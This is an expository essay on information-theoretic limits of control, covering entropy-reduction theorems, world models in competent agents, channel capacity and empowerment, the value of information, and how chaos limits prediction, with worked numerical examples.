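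| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Final entropy (bits) | Reduction (bits) | Most the theorem allows (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.938 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.851 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.637 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.108 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.829 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The first digit lowers the final entropy by 0.09 bits, and the fifth lowers it by 2.83 bits. A single extra bit of information can therefore lower the entropy by more than one bit. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the total reduction.

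B is 1 bit in this game, although the blind player in the table removes only 0.06 bits. A blind player would do best if the computer picked either 00000 or 11111 with equal probability. Typing 11111 would then always produce 00000, which removes 1 bit. No other starting distribution allows a larger reduction.

The theorem can also be used to test whether a player has information. If the entropy falls by more than 1 bit in this game, the player must know something about the computer's string. A fall of 2.17 bits implies at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player in the table has 4. A different starting distribution can give a minimum closer to the true figure. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player matches every time, the entropy falls from 4 bits to 0, and the player must have at least 3 bits of information.

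There is no such test in the other direction, because a player can have information and waste it. Suppose someone sees all five digits and types the opposite of each. Their string has 5 bits of mutual information with the computer's, but it never matches, so the entropy stays at 5 bits and they do worse than if they had guessed without looking.

### Trouble with the blind baseline

In the theorem, B allows the blind agent a different starting distribution from the sighted agent's. The inequality would be false under the more natural comparison, between a sighted agent and the best blind agent in the same situation.

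A harsher version of the game shows why. If the strings don't match, the computer now replaces its own string with one picked at random from the 31 strings other than 00000. Suppose it starts with either 01111 or 11111, with equal chances. A player who sees the first digit can match every time, which lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A player who doesn't see it can match at most half the time. The final string is then 00000 half the time and otherwise any of the 31 others, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 3.48 bits, which is 3.48 bits higher than for the player who saw one bit.

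In this version B is 0, because a blind player who is certain of the computer's string from the start can match it and leave the entropy at 0. The theorem then allows a reduction of 0 + 1 bits, which the sighted player achieves. A bit of information can therefore add at most one bit of entropy reduction relative to the theorem's baseline, but it can add much more relative to what the agent could have done blind in the same situation.

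Allowing any starting distribution also makes B too large in many cases. Suppose the room with the 4-degree heater had a button that opened all the windows and brought the temperature to 5 degrees in any weather. Pressing it blind would remove 3 bits, so B would rise from 0 to 3. The owner never presses it because they hate the cold. They still use 1 bit of information to run the heater, but the theorem no longer implies that they use any.

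This problem is worse for expected utility, where the same kind of theorem is true but useless because the bound holds without the information term. An agent's expected gain is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action, so it can't exceed the gain from the best pair. A blind agent can achieve that gain if it is certain to start in that pair's state. In the room with the 4-degree heater, the best pair heats the room from 16 degrees to 20, which is worth 7 units of utility. No sighted policy gains more than 7 on average, however much it observes.

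With a fixed starting distribution, information can raise expected utility, but the number of bits doesn't determine by how much. Looking at a fair coin supplies 1 bit whether the agent has bet a penny or a house on it.

### From lower entropy to a chosen goal

A 2026 generalisation changes both the aim and the baseline. The agent tries to bring the distribution of results close to a goal distribution. Its shortfall is the KL divergence of the goal from the results, averaged over the states of the environment. If the goal is to succeed every time, the shortfall in each state is minus the base-2 logarithm of the chance of success. This is 0 if success is certain, 1 bit if the chance is even and infinite if failure is certain.

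The baseline is a copy of the agent that takes each action just as often, but without looking. The theorem is then

shortfall of the copy − shortfall of the agent ≤ I(X;A) + correction

The correction depends on how far the agent still falls short of the goal, and it disappears when the agent reaches the goal exactly.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a person succeeds by going out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. They can also stay at home, which counts as failure. The best blind policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either weather and has a shortfall of 1 bit. Someone who succeeds every day has no shortfall, so they must be using at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

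Suppose they take the wrong option on 1% of wet days and 1% of dry days. Their shortfall is then 0.01 bits, 0.99 bits less than the copy's. The mutual information between their choice and the weather is only 0.92 bits, so the inequality would be false without the correction.

The original theorem can't show that the person with the umbrella uses any information, because they lower the entropy by only 0.92 bits and a blind policy can lower it by 1 bit. Someone who stays at home every day always fails, which takes the entropy from the weather's 1 bit to 0.

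For a larger example, suppose a service has six equally likely faults and five possible repairs. One repair fixes two of the faults, and each of the other four fixes one of the remaining faults. The best blind policy chooses the repair that fixes two faults a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, with a shortfall of 2.25 bits. An engineer who always picks the right repair must therefore have at least 2.25 bits of information about the fault.

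The original theorem gives a much weaker answer. The engineer lowers the entropy from 2.58 bits to 0, since the service always ends up working. A blind repairer always makes the same repair, which fixes only one of the six faults. If the fault is always one of the other five, the service always stays broken, so the entropy falls from 2.32 bits to 0. The engineer's success therefore implies only the difference, 0.26 bits of information. The new theorem does better because, under it, the blind repairer gets no credit for certain failure.

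A goal distribution can also be spread out. A poker player who always raised with a particular hand would be easy to beat, so good play may require raising, calling and folding in certain proportions. If we measured control by entropy alone, always choosing the same one of the three would look like better control.

The new theorem is therefore closer to the first sense of control, reaching outcomes the agent prefers, but it measures closeness to a distribution rather than utility. The penalty is infinite if failure is certain in even one state, even if that state is rare and the owner hardly cares about it.

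### What thinking can add

An agent's action depends on the environment only through what the agent has observed. Call the observation O. The data processing inequality then limits how much the action can reflect the starting state:

I(X;A) ≤ I(X;O)

Every step between the observation and the action, including thinking, is processing. The crude gauge in the unheated room supplies 1 bit about the temperature, so no heater setting worked out from it can carry more than 1 bit about the temperature. A clever owner might do better by remembering that there was frost on the grass at noon, but then the frost is also part of O.

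Thinking can't create information about the world that observation didn't supply, but it determines how much of that information is used to choose an action. Someone who sees all five digits in the guessing game and types 11111 whatever they are has 5 bits available and uses none of them.

It also determines whether the information in the action is useful. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible rules for turning the computer's string into the player's, and only 32 lower the entropy to 0. A rule picked at random gives the player's string about 4.2 bits of mutual information with the computer's, on average, yet leaves the final entropy at about 4.93 bits, almost exactly what a sensible blind player achieves. Finding one of the 32 good rules is a 155-bit selection in Ashby's sense. In this game a good rule is easy to see, but in other environments finding one could be very hard.

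Touchette and Lloyd's work on controllers that correct errors gives a less obvious case. Suppose the room's distance from 20 degrees follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and so does the thermometer's error. The thermometer then supplies half a bit of information. A device that corrects the full error the thermometer shows replaces the room's error with the thermometer's, so the standard deviation stays at 2 degrees. A device that corrects half of it reduces the standard deviation to 1.4 degrees, which lowers the entropy by half a bit. Both devices have the same thermometer, heating and cooling, and their actions carry the same amount of information about the room. The second device does better because its rule is better, and someone could find that rule by reasoning about how far to trust the thermometer.

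The second device already achieves everything the theorem allows, so no better rule exists for that thermometer. A more intelligent designer would need a better thermometer or a different kind of action to improve on it.

Some information doesn't give an agent any more control over an outcome. For example, suppose an agent wants a coin to be heads up, which it already is nine times in ten, and gets a glimpse of it that is wrong one time in ten. The glimpse provides 0.21 bits of information about the coin. When the coin looks like tails, it is equally likely to be heads or tails, so turning it over doesn't help. When it looks like heads, the agent should leave it alone. Even the best policy ends with heads nine times in ten, the same as without the glimpse.

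An agent can often choose what to observe, which makes the data processing inequality less restrictive than it might appear. In the unheated room, asking whether the temperature is 16 yields 0.54 bits on average, while asking whether it is below 20 yields 1 bit. Intelligence helps an agent ask better questions, which may give it far more information over a long period.

Shannon's measures also count an agent as knowing everything that follows from what it has observed. By these measures, someone who holds a coded message and its key has all the information in the message, even if they don't know how to decode it. Much of the benefit of intelligence for real agents may come from working out what follows from what they already know, and I(X;O) does not measure this benefit.

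"Control requires information" and "more intelligence gives more control" are therefore different claims. The first is a theorem about any entropy reduction greater than B, and it applies to all agents, however intelligent. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) makes a similar point in a related branch of control engineering, where information-theoretic limits hold for every stabilising controller that doesn't use information from the future, including those that learn. The second claim is true only while an agent is getting less from its information and actions than it could. The theorems limit how much it could get, but they don't show how close real agents are to that limit.

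### Competence at many goals requires a model

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is about information on the current state of the environment, such as tonight's temperature. An agent also needs information about how the environment works, such as what the heater does. A heater switch is enough to satisfy the good regulator theorem, so that theorem does not show that successful agents must have a model of how the environment works, though it seemed to.

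Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result by considering agents that can pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the state completely, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. It follows a definite rule that turns a goal and the history so far into an action. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

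The agent is competent to depth n if, for every goal of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can watch such an agent respond to different goals can work out every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

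An unreliable heater that works on 70 per cent of tries illustrates the method. The agent is given a choice of two goals. It can press a red button and then have the heater work at most k times in the next 100 tries, or press a green button and have it work more than k times. When k is 20, the second goal is much easier, so a competent agent presses green. When k is 90, it presses red. A perfect agent switches from green to red when k reaches 70, which reveals how reliable the heater is without anyone asking the agent directly. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different k, because it loses little by choosing wrongly when the two goals are almost equally likely to be achieved.

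For an event with a 50 per cent chance, an agent that is perfect at goals of depth 101 reveals the probability to within 7 percentage points, and an agent that succeeds half as often reveals it to within 10. But if the chance is 1 per cent, the possible error for the perfect agent is 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the chance itself. An agent can therefore be competent at goals of this depth while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

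Agents that care only about the next state needn't have a model in this sense. Someone who always pulls the lever that pays more often may be acting perfectly whether it pays 99 per cent of the time or 2 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices about immediate results place no limits on any single transition probability. Planning over several steps does require estimates of these probabilities.

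They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and their behaviour yielded a more accurate model. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The test is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the agents saw all of it.

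Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment or choose at random. For random agents in fully visible environments, the proof requires δ to be below one half. This condition makes sense because an agent that tosses a fair coin between two goals gets at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing which is easier. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

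Competence at a single goal reveals much less about the environment. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions, and treat all possible transition probabilities as equally likely beforehand. Observing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward then provides exactly n · log₂ m bits about the environment. With eight states and two actions, that is 8 bits, just enough to pick one of the 256 possible policies. Listing all the transition probabilities to several decimal places would take far more bits.

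Whether this counts as having a model depends on what "model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator. Richens and colleagues mean that the agent's policy contains enough information for someone to reconstruct the transition probabilities. They don't claim that the agent uses a model to plan, and a very large table of goals and actions would satisfy their theorem. Their requirement is still much stronger than the good regulator theorem's, since a policy that always takes the same action can't meet it.

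The result is evidence that an agent must learn a great deal before it can pursue many long-term goals well. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can't learn how its environment works has no guarantee of succeeding at such goals. An accurate model doesn't guarantee success either, because the agent might plan badly with it.

Competence in their sense also doesn't imply much control, because it is relative to the best that any agent could do. If the goal is for the unreliable heater to work on all of the next ten tries, even a perfect agent with a perfect model has only about a 3 per cent chance of success (0.7 to the tenth power).

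## When a few bits control much, and when control fades with distance

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem concerns how predictable an agent can make the outcome. The third sense of control is instead the number of different outcomes the agent could choose between, and a few bits of information can sometimes increase that number enormously.

### Control as channel capacity

Channel capacity measures this range of choice. It treats the agent's action A as a message and the outcome Y as what arrives:

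C = max I(A;Y)

The owner's dial, with its eight reliable settings, has a capacity of 3 bits. Suppose the dial is worn, so that half the time the room ends up one degree above the setting, or at 16 if the setting is 23. An owner who uses only the settings 16, 18, 20 and 22 can still choose between four pairs of temperatures that don't overlap, so the capacity is 2 bits.

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to what its sensors register afterwards. Because the measure uses the agent's own sensors, it counts only control the agent can perceive. Eyes add nothing to an agent's empowerment in the dark unless it can produce a flash. Turning a page with the left hand or the right is the same action to an agent that sees only the page, but two different actions to one that also feels its hands.

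Their test world is a grid in which the agent can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring squares. In four steps it can make 625 different sequences of moves but can end on only 41 squares. Its empowerment is therefore at most log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits, even if it senses its position perfectly. If its sensor reports only which of four nearby points has the strongest signal, there are four possible readings and the limit is 2 bits.

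Klyubin and colleagues suggest that animals may do well by seeking empowerment for its own sake, much as players of the board game Othello do well by keeping many moves open. But as a measure of control, empowerment does not depend on what the agent wants. A dial with eight settings from 40 to 47 degrees also has a capacity of 3 bits, but it would be useless to an owner who likes 20 degrees.

Their definition assumes that the agent chooses its actions without observing the state of the environment, and they note that knowing this state may raise the capacity. For example, an owner who could see in advance whether the worn dial was about to slip could correct for it and have any of the eight temperatures, so one bit of observation would add one bit of control.

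### Wentworth's conjecture and the password

Wentworth conjectured that observing a variable O increases an agent's control by at most H(O) bits. In his set-up, the agent receives a random goal G, observes O, and acts, which leads to an outcome Y. Its control is the largest possible value of I(G;Y), the most that someone could learn about the goal by looking at the outcome. This is the capacity of a channel from policies to outcomes, since the agent can respond to what it sees and so chooses a policy rather than an action.

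This is true of Touchette and Lloyd's coin, which the agent can only turn over or leave alone. The capacity is 0 if the agent acts without looking at the coin, and 1 bit if it looks first, because it can then produce heads or tails at will.

Wentworth found a counterexample, building on suggestions from a reader. The environment picks a new random password of 50 binary digits each time, and the agent submits a guess along with a message of a million binary digits. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that knows the password has a capacity of a million bits, so each of the 50 bits observed adds almost 20,000 bits of control on average. An agent that knows only some of the digits has to guess the rest.

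| Digits known | Chance of a correct guess | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 0.0000000009 |
| 30 | 2⁻²⁰ | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 977 |
| 49 | 1/2 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The last digit alone is worth half a million bits.

Another counterexample, in which the agent observes only one bit, came from the discussion of the conjecture. Jafar had already described essentially the same channel in *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information*, work he partly presented in 2005. The agent sends a whole number. The environment lets through either only even numbers or only odd ones, with equal probability, and replaces the others with a blank. With 1,024 possible numbers, the capacity is 5 bits if the agent doesn't know which kind will get through and 9 bits if it does. With about a million numbers, the capacities are 10 and 19 bits. The one bit of observation nearly doubles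 the capacity, and the gain grows without limit as the range of numbers increases.

Jafar also proves that the bit has this effect only if the agent learns it. If the person reading the outcome learns it instead, the capacity rises by at most 1 bit. The agent also has to learn it in time to use it. In this example the environment chooses between even and odd afresh each time, so a complete record of its past choices would not help.

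Wentworth suspected that one bit of observation could do little more than double an agent's capacity, because an agent that can't observe a fair bit can always guess it and be right half the time. Jafar's result about the reader gives a proof of roughly this:

1. Suppose the reader learns the bit but the agent doesn't. The agent guesses whichever value would allow it more control, and acts on the guess. It is right half the time, and the reader knows when, so it has at least half the capacity of an agent that sees the bit.
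2. Keeping the bit from the reader as well lowers the capacity by at most 1 bit.

It follows that

sighted capacity ≤ 2 × (blind capacity + 1)

For k fair bits, the same steps give 2^k × (blind capacity + k). The factor of 2^k can occur, as in the password example, where knowing the 50 digits multiplies the capacity by 2⁵⁰.

None of this contradicts the one-for-one limit on entropy reduction. A blind agent in the password example is almost certain to get the outcome 0, so the entropy of the outcome is already practically zero and no observation could lower it much. An agent that knows the password and has a random goal raises the entropy to a million bits. The blind agent therefore has nearly perfect control if we measure control by low entropy, but almost none if we measure it by capacity.

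Suppose instead that a wrong guess left a million random digits in place. An agent that knew the password could then remove a million bits of entropy by overwriting them. The theorem would still hold, because its baseline also covers a blind agent that faces the same password every time, and that agent could remove a million bits too by typing it.

### Does the world work like a lock?

One reader thought the counterexample was something of a cheat. A short key does give people enormous leverage, but only because someone has built a lock and put something behind it. The reader argued that if the whole world worked this way, there would be magic, and a small, specific gesture could produce massive results.

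Ordinary noise is a good test of this reply. *On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems* (Merhav, 2020) reports a theorem by Lapidoth and Marti about a channel that adds noise following a bell curve to a signal of limited power. If a helper who can see the noise describes it to the sender at a rate of R bits per use of the channel, the capacity rises by exactly R bits per use. For example, if the signal is 15 times as powerful as the noise, one bit of help per use raises the capacity from 2 bits per use to 3.

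Wentworth's conjecture is therefore true for this kind of channel, which supports the reader's view. Misjudging the noise shifts the signal only a little, whereas getting one digit of the password wrong loses the entire message. How the helper uses the bits still matters, though. In Lapidoth and Marti's scheme, the helper describes a tiny part of the noise very precisely and leaves out the rest, so the sender can cancel almost all of the noise in that part.

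In other channels, a few bits can have a much larger effect. In *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014), two senders share a channel, and a third party who hears from both sends them the same short message. For one sequence of channels, numbered by m, a message of log(m log m) bits raises the senders' combined capacity by an amount proportional to m. Going from m = 1,000 to m = 1,000,000 adds only about 11 bits to the message but makes the gain about a thousand times as large. The proof shows that such channels are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

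Another reader gave examples that nobody had designed as locks. Knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, lets people produce huge amounts of fertiliser and explosives. If there were 1,000 candidate catalysts, identifying the right one would take only 10 bits.

The sceptical reader answered that this is knowledge of the laws of nature rather than of the present state of the world. To use it, a chemist also needs to know that a particular tank contains the right ingredients and that they are reasonably pure. On this view, the more ammonia the chemist produces, the more they have to know about the state of the world.

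He tested the idea in a toy world, a string of bits that changes only through reversible operations. A lock in this world might work by comparing two bits and, if they match, swapping two others. Describing this operation means giving four positions in the string. In a world of about a million bits, each position takes 20 bits to state, so controlling one bit requires 80 bits of knowledge. But if the same comparison swaps a run of 1,000 bits, the four positions and the length of the run take only 90 bits to state, while describing each swap separately would take 80,000.

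He concluded that there was no general limit on the leverage, provided that the world was already set up to allow it. That is much weaker than the claim that someone must have built a lock. Leverage of this kind needs an environment in which the wrong action achieves almost nothing and the right one works on a large scale. Locks are like this by design, and some chemical reactions are like this without anyone's having arranged it. Whether more intelligence gives more control in this way therefore depends partly on how many such opportunities remain to be found, which no theorem about channels can settle. (A password may also just give access to resources that somebody else has accumulated.)

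### The value of a bit

Capacity measures what an agent could bring about, whether or not it wants to. In the 1960s Ruslan Stratonovich and his colleagues developed a theory of what information is worth to an agent with a utility function. Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe (2024), in *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case*, define the value of I bits as

V(I) = U(I) − U(0)

U(0) is the highest expected utility the agent can achieve without information, and U(I) is the highest it can achieve when the mutual information between the state of the world and its choice is at most I.

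On this definition, information never has increasing returns. Suppose 2 bits seemed to be worth 10 units of utility and 1 bit only 3. An agent could then get 2 bits half the time and none the rest of the time. It would use an average of 1 bit and gain an average of 5 units, so 1 bit must be worth at least 5.

Each extra bit of information often helps much less than the one before. Suppose an agent has to estimate a temperature that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and its loss is proportional to the square of its error. Each bit can at best halve the typical error, from 2 degrees to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.25. At that rate, the mean squared error falls by 3 with the first bit, 0.75 with the second and 0.19 with the third.

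Formulas like this give a limit on how well any estimation method can do with a given amount of information. Belavkin and colleagues use one to judge forecasts of Bitcoin's daily price changes. Their limit is only approximate, because they estimate the information in past prices with a formula that assumes a bell curve. Bitcoin has more extreme price changes than a bell curve would produce, so the formula tends to underestimate the information, and a good enough forecaster might beat their limit.

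The password seems to be an exception to the rule about returns, since each digit is worth more than the one before. This apparent exception arises because "one bit" can mean two things. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) distinguishes Shannon's version of the limit, which restricts mutual information, from a version named after Ralph Hartley, which restricts the number of different messages the agent might receive.

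Under Hartley's limit, an agent that receives one bit gets one of two possible messages. It can make at most one guess for each message, so its chance of guessing a 50-digit binary password is at most 2 in 2⁵⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁹, which is about 1 in 560 trillion. Learning the first digit is enough to reach this maximum.

Shannon's limit applies to the average, so an informant could reveal the whole password on one occasion in 50 and nothing on the other 49. This also averages 1 bit per occasion, but the agent guesses correctly at least 2% of the time, and the best possible design achieves about 2.3%. In Wentworth's example, a 2% chance would give the agent an average of 20,000 bits of control, whereas learning only the first digit would give it about two billionths of a bit.

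*The Value of Information and Circular Settings* (2023) shows the same kind of gap in Stratonovich's example of finding a passenger who is equally likely to be at any of 8 or 16 places. The agent can pay to learn which half, quarter or eighth of the places to look in. On a graph, the values of these answers lie below the curve for Shannon's version.

Stratonovich's main result was that the two versions become equivalent when an agent faces very many similar problems together. For example, suppose an agent faces 50 safes, each with its own 50-digit password, and may ask 50 yes-or-no questions. It will almost certainly open nothing if it asks for the first digit of every password, but if it asks for every digit of one password, it will open one safe in 50, which is the 2% that Shannon's version allows. The agent receives 50 bits either way, so the difference comes entirely from choosing better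 questions.

### Control over the distant future

An action usually affects the distant future through a long series of intermediate steps. In 2022 Wentworth argued that bits of optimisation can only be lost along the way. He measured optimisation as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with the agent and the distribution in a reference case without it.

Let A be the agent's action and M the first thing it affects. The divergence for the two together can be split up in two ways:

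D(A, M) = D(A) + D(M|A) = D(M) + D(A|M)

Only the agent differs between the two cases, so M responds to any given action in the same way in both, and D(M|A) is 0. The last term, D(A|M), can't be negative, so D(M) is at most D(A). The same reasoning applies to each later step, as long as the action affects that step only through the one before it. Textbooks use this known result to derive a version of the second law of thermodynamics.

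The password example follows this rule, although it appears to break it. Suppose the reference case is random typing. A particular guess and message together depart from random typing by 1,000,050 bits. If the agent knows the password, the outcome also departs from the reference case by 1,000,050 bits, because random typing would produce that message with a probability of 2 to the power −1,000,050. If the agent is guessing, all but about a billionth of a bit is lost between the action and the outcome. Knowing the password therefore prevents the loss of bits that the agent put into its action, rather than creating a million bits of control.

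Noise causes a more gradual loss. Suppose someone places a coin heads up instead of tossing it, which is 1 bit of optimisation. The coin then passes along a line of people, each of whom accidentally turns it over one time in ten. After n people, the chance of heads is ½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ.

| People | Chance of heads | Bits remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
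| 10 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.0001 |

The last column is also the channel capacity from the coin's first position to its latest one. By the data processing inequality, this capacity can't increase along the line either.

The loss depends on the error rate as well as the number of steps. If each person turned the coin over only one time in a million, 0.99 bits would remain after a thousand people. Correcting errors also reduces the loss. Suppose the line passes along three coins, all starting heads up, and each person finishes by setting all three to match the majority. With the original error rate of one in ten per coin, 0.24 bits remain after ten people instead of 0.008. This method takes 3 bits of optimisation at the start instead of 1, and everyone in the line must make the corrections.

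According to Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem*, as the number of steps grows without limit, the only information that survives is information that the steps conserve perfectly. In the line of people, information about which way up the coin started eventually disappears. But if nobody ever loses or adds a coin, people at the far end can still tell whether there was a coin at all.

This suggests that someone who acts once is more likely to influence the far future by working through things that persist or that others keep repairing. The extinction of a species, for instance, lasts much longer than most changes in the size of its population. The theorem counts only the optimisation in an agent's original action, so an agent that stays around can regain control by acting again. Someone at the twentieth place in the line who looks at the coin and turns it heads up restores the whole bit.

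How much Wentworth's limit rules out depends on the reference case. One reader imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second, and asked what the craziest thing a player could cause in an hour would be. The player makes 36 million binary choices, so anything they can reliably bring about must have a probability of at least 2 to the power −36,000,000 under random inputs. Another reader objected that when nobody is playing, the game receives no inputs rather than random ones. Pressing a single key is an infinite departure from that reference case, so the limit rules out nothing.

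Wentworth's theorem limits how precisely an agent can select a distant outcome, but it doesn't limit how large an effect the agent can have. A reader imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start up a superintelligence, which then reshapes the world. This takes few bits, since random typing would produce those lines with a probability that isn't especially small. Wentworth agreed, but pointed out that the sender couldn't choose what the superintelligence would aim for without supplying more bits.

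## Chaotic systems: where prediction fails and whether control survives

In a chaotic system, control can fade even if nothing goes wrong along the way, because the system enlarges any error present at the start. This differs from the line of people passing a coin along, where control fades because everyone makes mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the popular image of a butterfly in Argentina whose wings cause a tornado in Texas three weeks later. If intelligence gives control mainly by predicting the results of actions, chaos should limit how much control it can add.

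### The prediction horizon

The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

next x = r · x · (1 − x)

When r is 3.7825, a value that Touchette and Lloyd use in their simulations, the numbers jump about without settling down, and two sequences that start very close together soon move apart. Each step multiplies a small gap between them by the slope of the rule at that point, ignoring its sign. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run average of the base-2 logarithm of this factor:

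λ = average of log₂ |slope|

Here λ is 0.59 bits per step, so a small gap typically grows by a factor of 2^0.59, or about 1.5, each step. A gap of one millionth takes about 28 steps to reach a tenth. A system is chaotic if it stays within bounds and λ is positive.

An initial error e grows to e · 2^(λt) after time t. If a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size E, solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

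T = (1/λ) · log₂(E/e)

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, λ is half a bit per day, and halving the initial error extends the horizon by two days. Making the initial measurement a million times more accurate halves the error about 20 times, which adds about 40 days.

The weather may be harder to predict than this. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that if small errors grow fast enough compared with large ones, the prediction horizon is strictly finite. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) quotes the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's proposal that some fluids have such a horizon, which no reduction in the initial error can lengthen.

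The reason is that errors spread from small eddies to larger ones, and small eddies change faster. In the scaling argument of *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, the time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large is multiplied by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, each time the starting size is halved. If the last step, from eddies half the size of a weather system to the whole system, takes 5 days, the steps before it take 3.1 days, 2 days, 1.2 days and so on, and infinitely many steps total only 13.5 days. Observing everything down to about a thousandth of the system's size gives 13.4 days, and finer observations could add at most about three hours. The argument applies to three-dimensional turbulence but not to two-dimensional flow. Large weather systems are broad and shallow, so it is uncertain how closely they follow it.

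### The argument from chaos

Writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some skills have a low ceiling. They consider an agent with unlimited cognitive ability and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Every forecast starts with some uncertainty.
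2. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially, so reducing it at the start gives only logarithmic returns.
3. Some of the systems people care about are chaotic, including the weather and probably parts of the human brain.
4. An agent that can't predict what will happen can't plan well enough to succeed consistently.

It would follow that in such systems even unlimited intelligence soon stops being much use.

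The first premise covers several kinds of uncertainty. Instruments have finite precision, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise. Thinking harder about the same readings won't remove these limits on measurement. Heninger and Johnson also list numerical errors and theories that nobody has tested in the relevant conditions, and better thinking can reduce the uncertainty from both. Suppose a forecaster's faulty model causes an initial error 1,000 times as large as the error from the instruments. If errors double every two days, a perfect model would add about 20 days to the forecast, and any further gain would require better instruments.

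The second premise is mathematical, the third is a claim about the world, and the fourth is about thinking, because it concerns what a good plan has to contain.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how fast uncertainty about a ball's path can grow. The ball moves without friction between three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, which are at least L = 5 cm apart. If two possible paths are a tiny distance d apart, they hit the first disk at points where its surface directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. After the bounce, the paths separate at twice that angle, so they are at least 2L/R × d apart when they reach the next disk. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a disk.

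The Lyapunov exponent is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits per bounce. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a forecaster could predict about three bounces. Making the camera a million times more accurate, to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces.

Heninger says that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than this, but this is wrong for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows about ten million times more precision, enough to predict a little over 20 bounces. The mistake hardly affects his argument, because the extra precision adds only ten bounces, and heat or slightly rough surfaces would probably make the forecast fail sooner.

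Heninger and Johnson don't claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. An agent may be able to predict averages when it can't predict individual events, as with climate and weather, although in some systems the averages also change unpredictably. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

### Correcting instead of forecasting

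The fourth premise is the weak one. Heninger's calculation describes a ball that nobody touches after launching it, but a pinball player can redirect the ball with flippers. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* reports that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Heninger explains that they catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that returns it to them. Each shot requires only a short forecast, and catching the ball removes the error that has built up.

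Sensitivity can also help an agent that keeps intervening, because it lets tiny pushes have large effects. The agent only has to forecast as far as its next push. But its uncertainty about the system's state grows as fast as the effect of a push, so the push generally has to be larger than the uncertainty. Even if there is a point where a butterfly's wings could stop a hurricane, as a commenter argued there must be if they can cause one, an agent can't use it without measuring the air precisely enough to find it.

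How much an agent must observe depends on how fast errors grow. Suppose a deviation from a target doubles every day, and the agent has to keep it within one unit in either direction. If the agent corrects it daily, it needs to know the deviation to within half a unit, because the remaining error will double before the next correction. If it corrects every ten days, it needs to know the deviation to within 1/1,024 of a unit. Each daily reading must supply 1 bit and each ten-day reading 10 bits, so the agent needs an average of 1 bit per day in either case.

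The data-rate theorem generalises this. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the standard version for linear systems, in which the agent must receive information at a rate of at least

R = Σ log₂ |growth factor|

The sum covers only the directions in which deviations grow. If deviations grow by factors of 2 and 1.5 per step in two directions and halve in a third, the system requires 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step.

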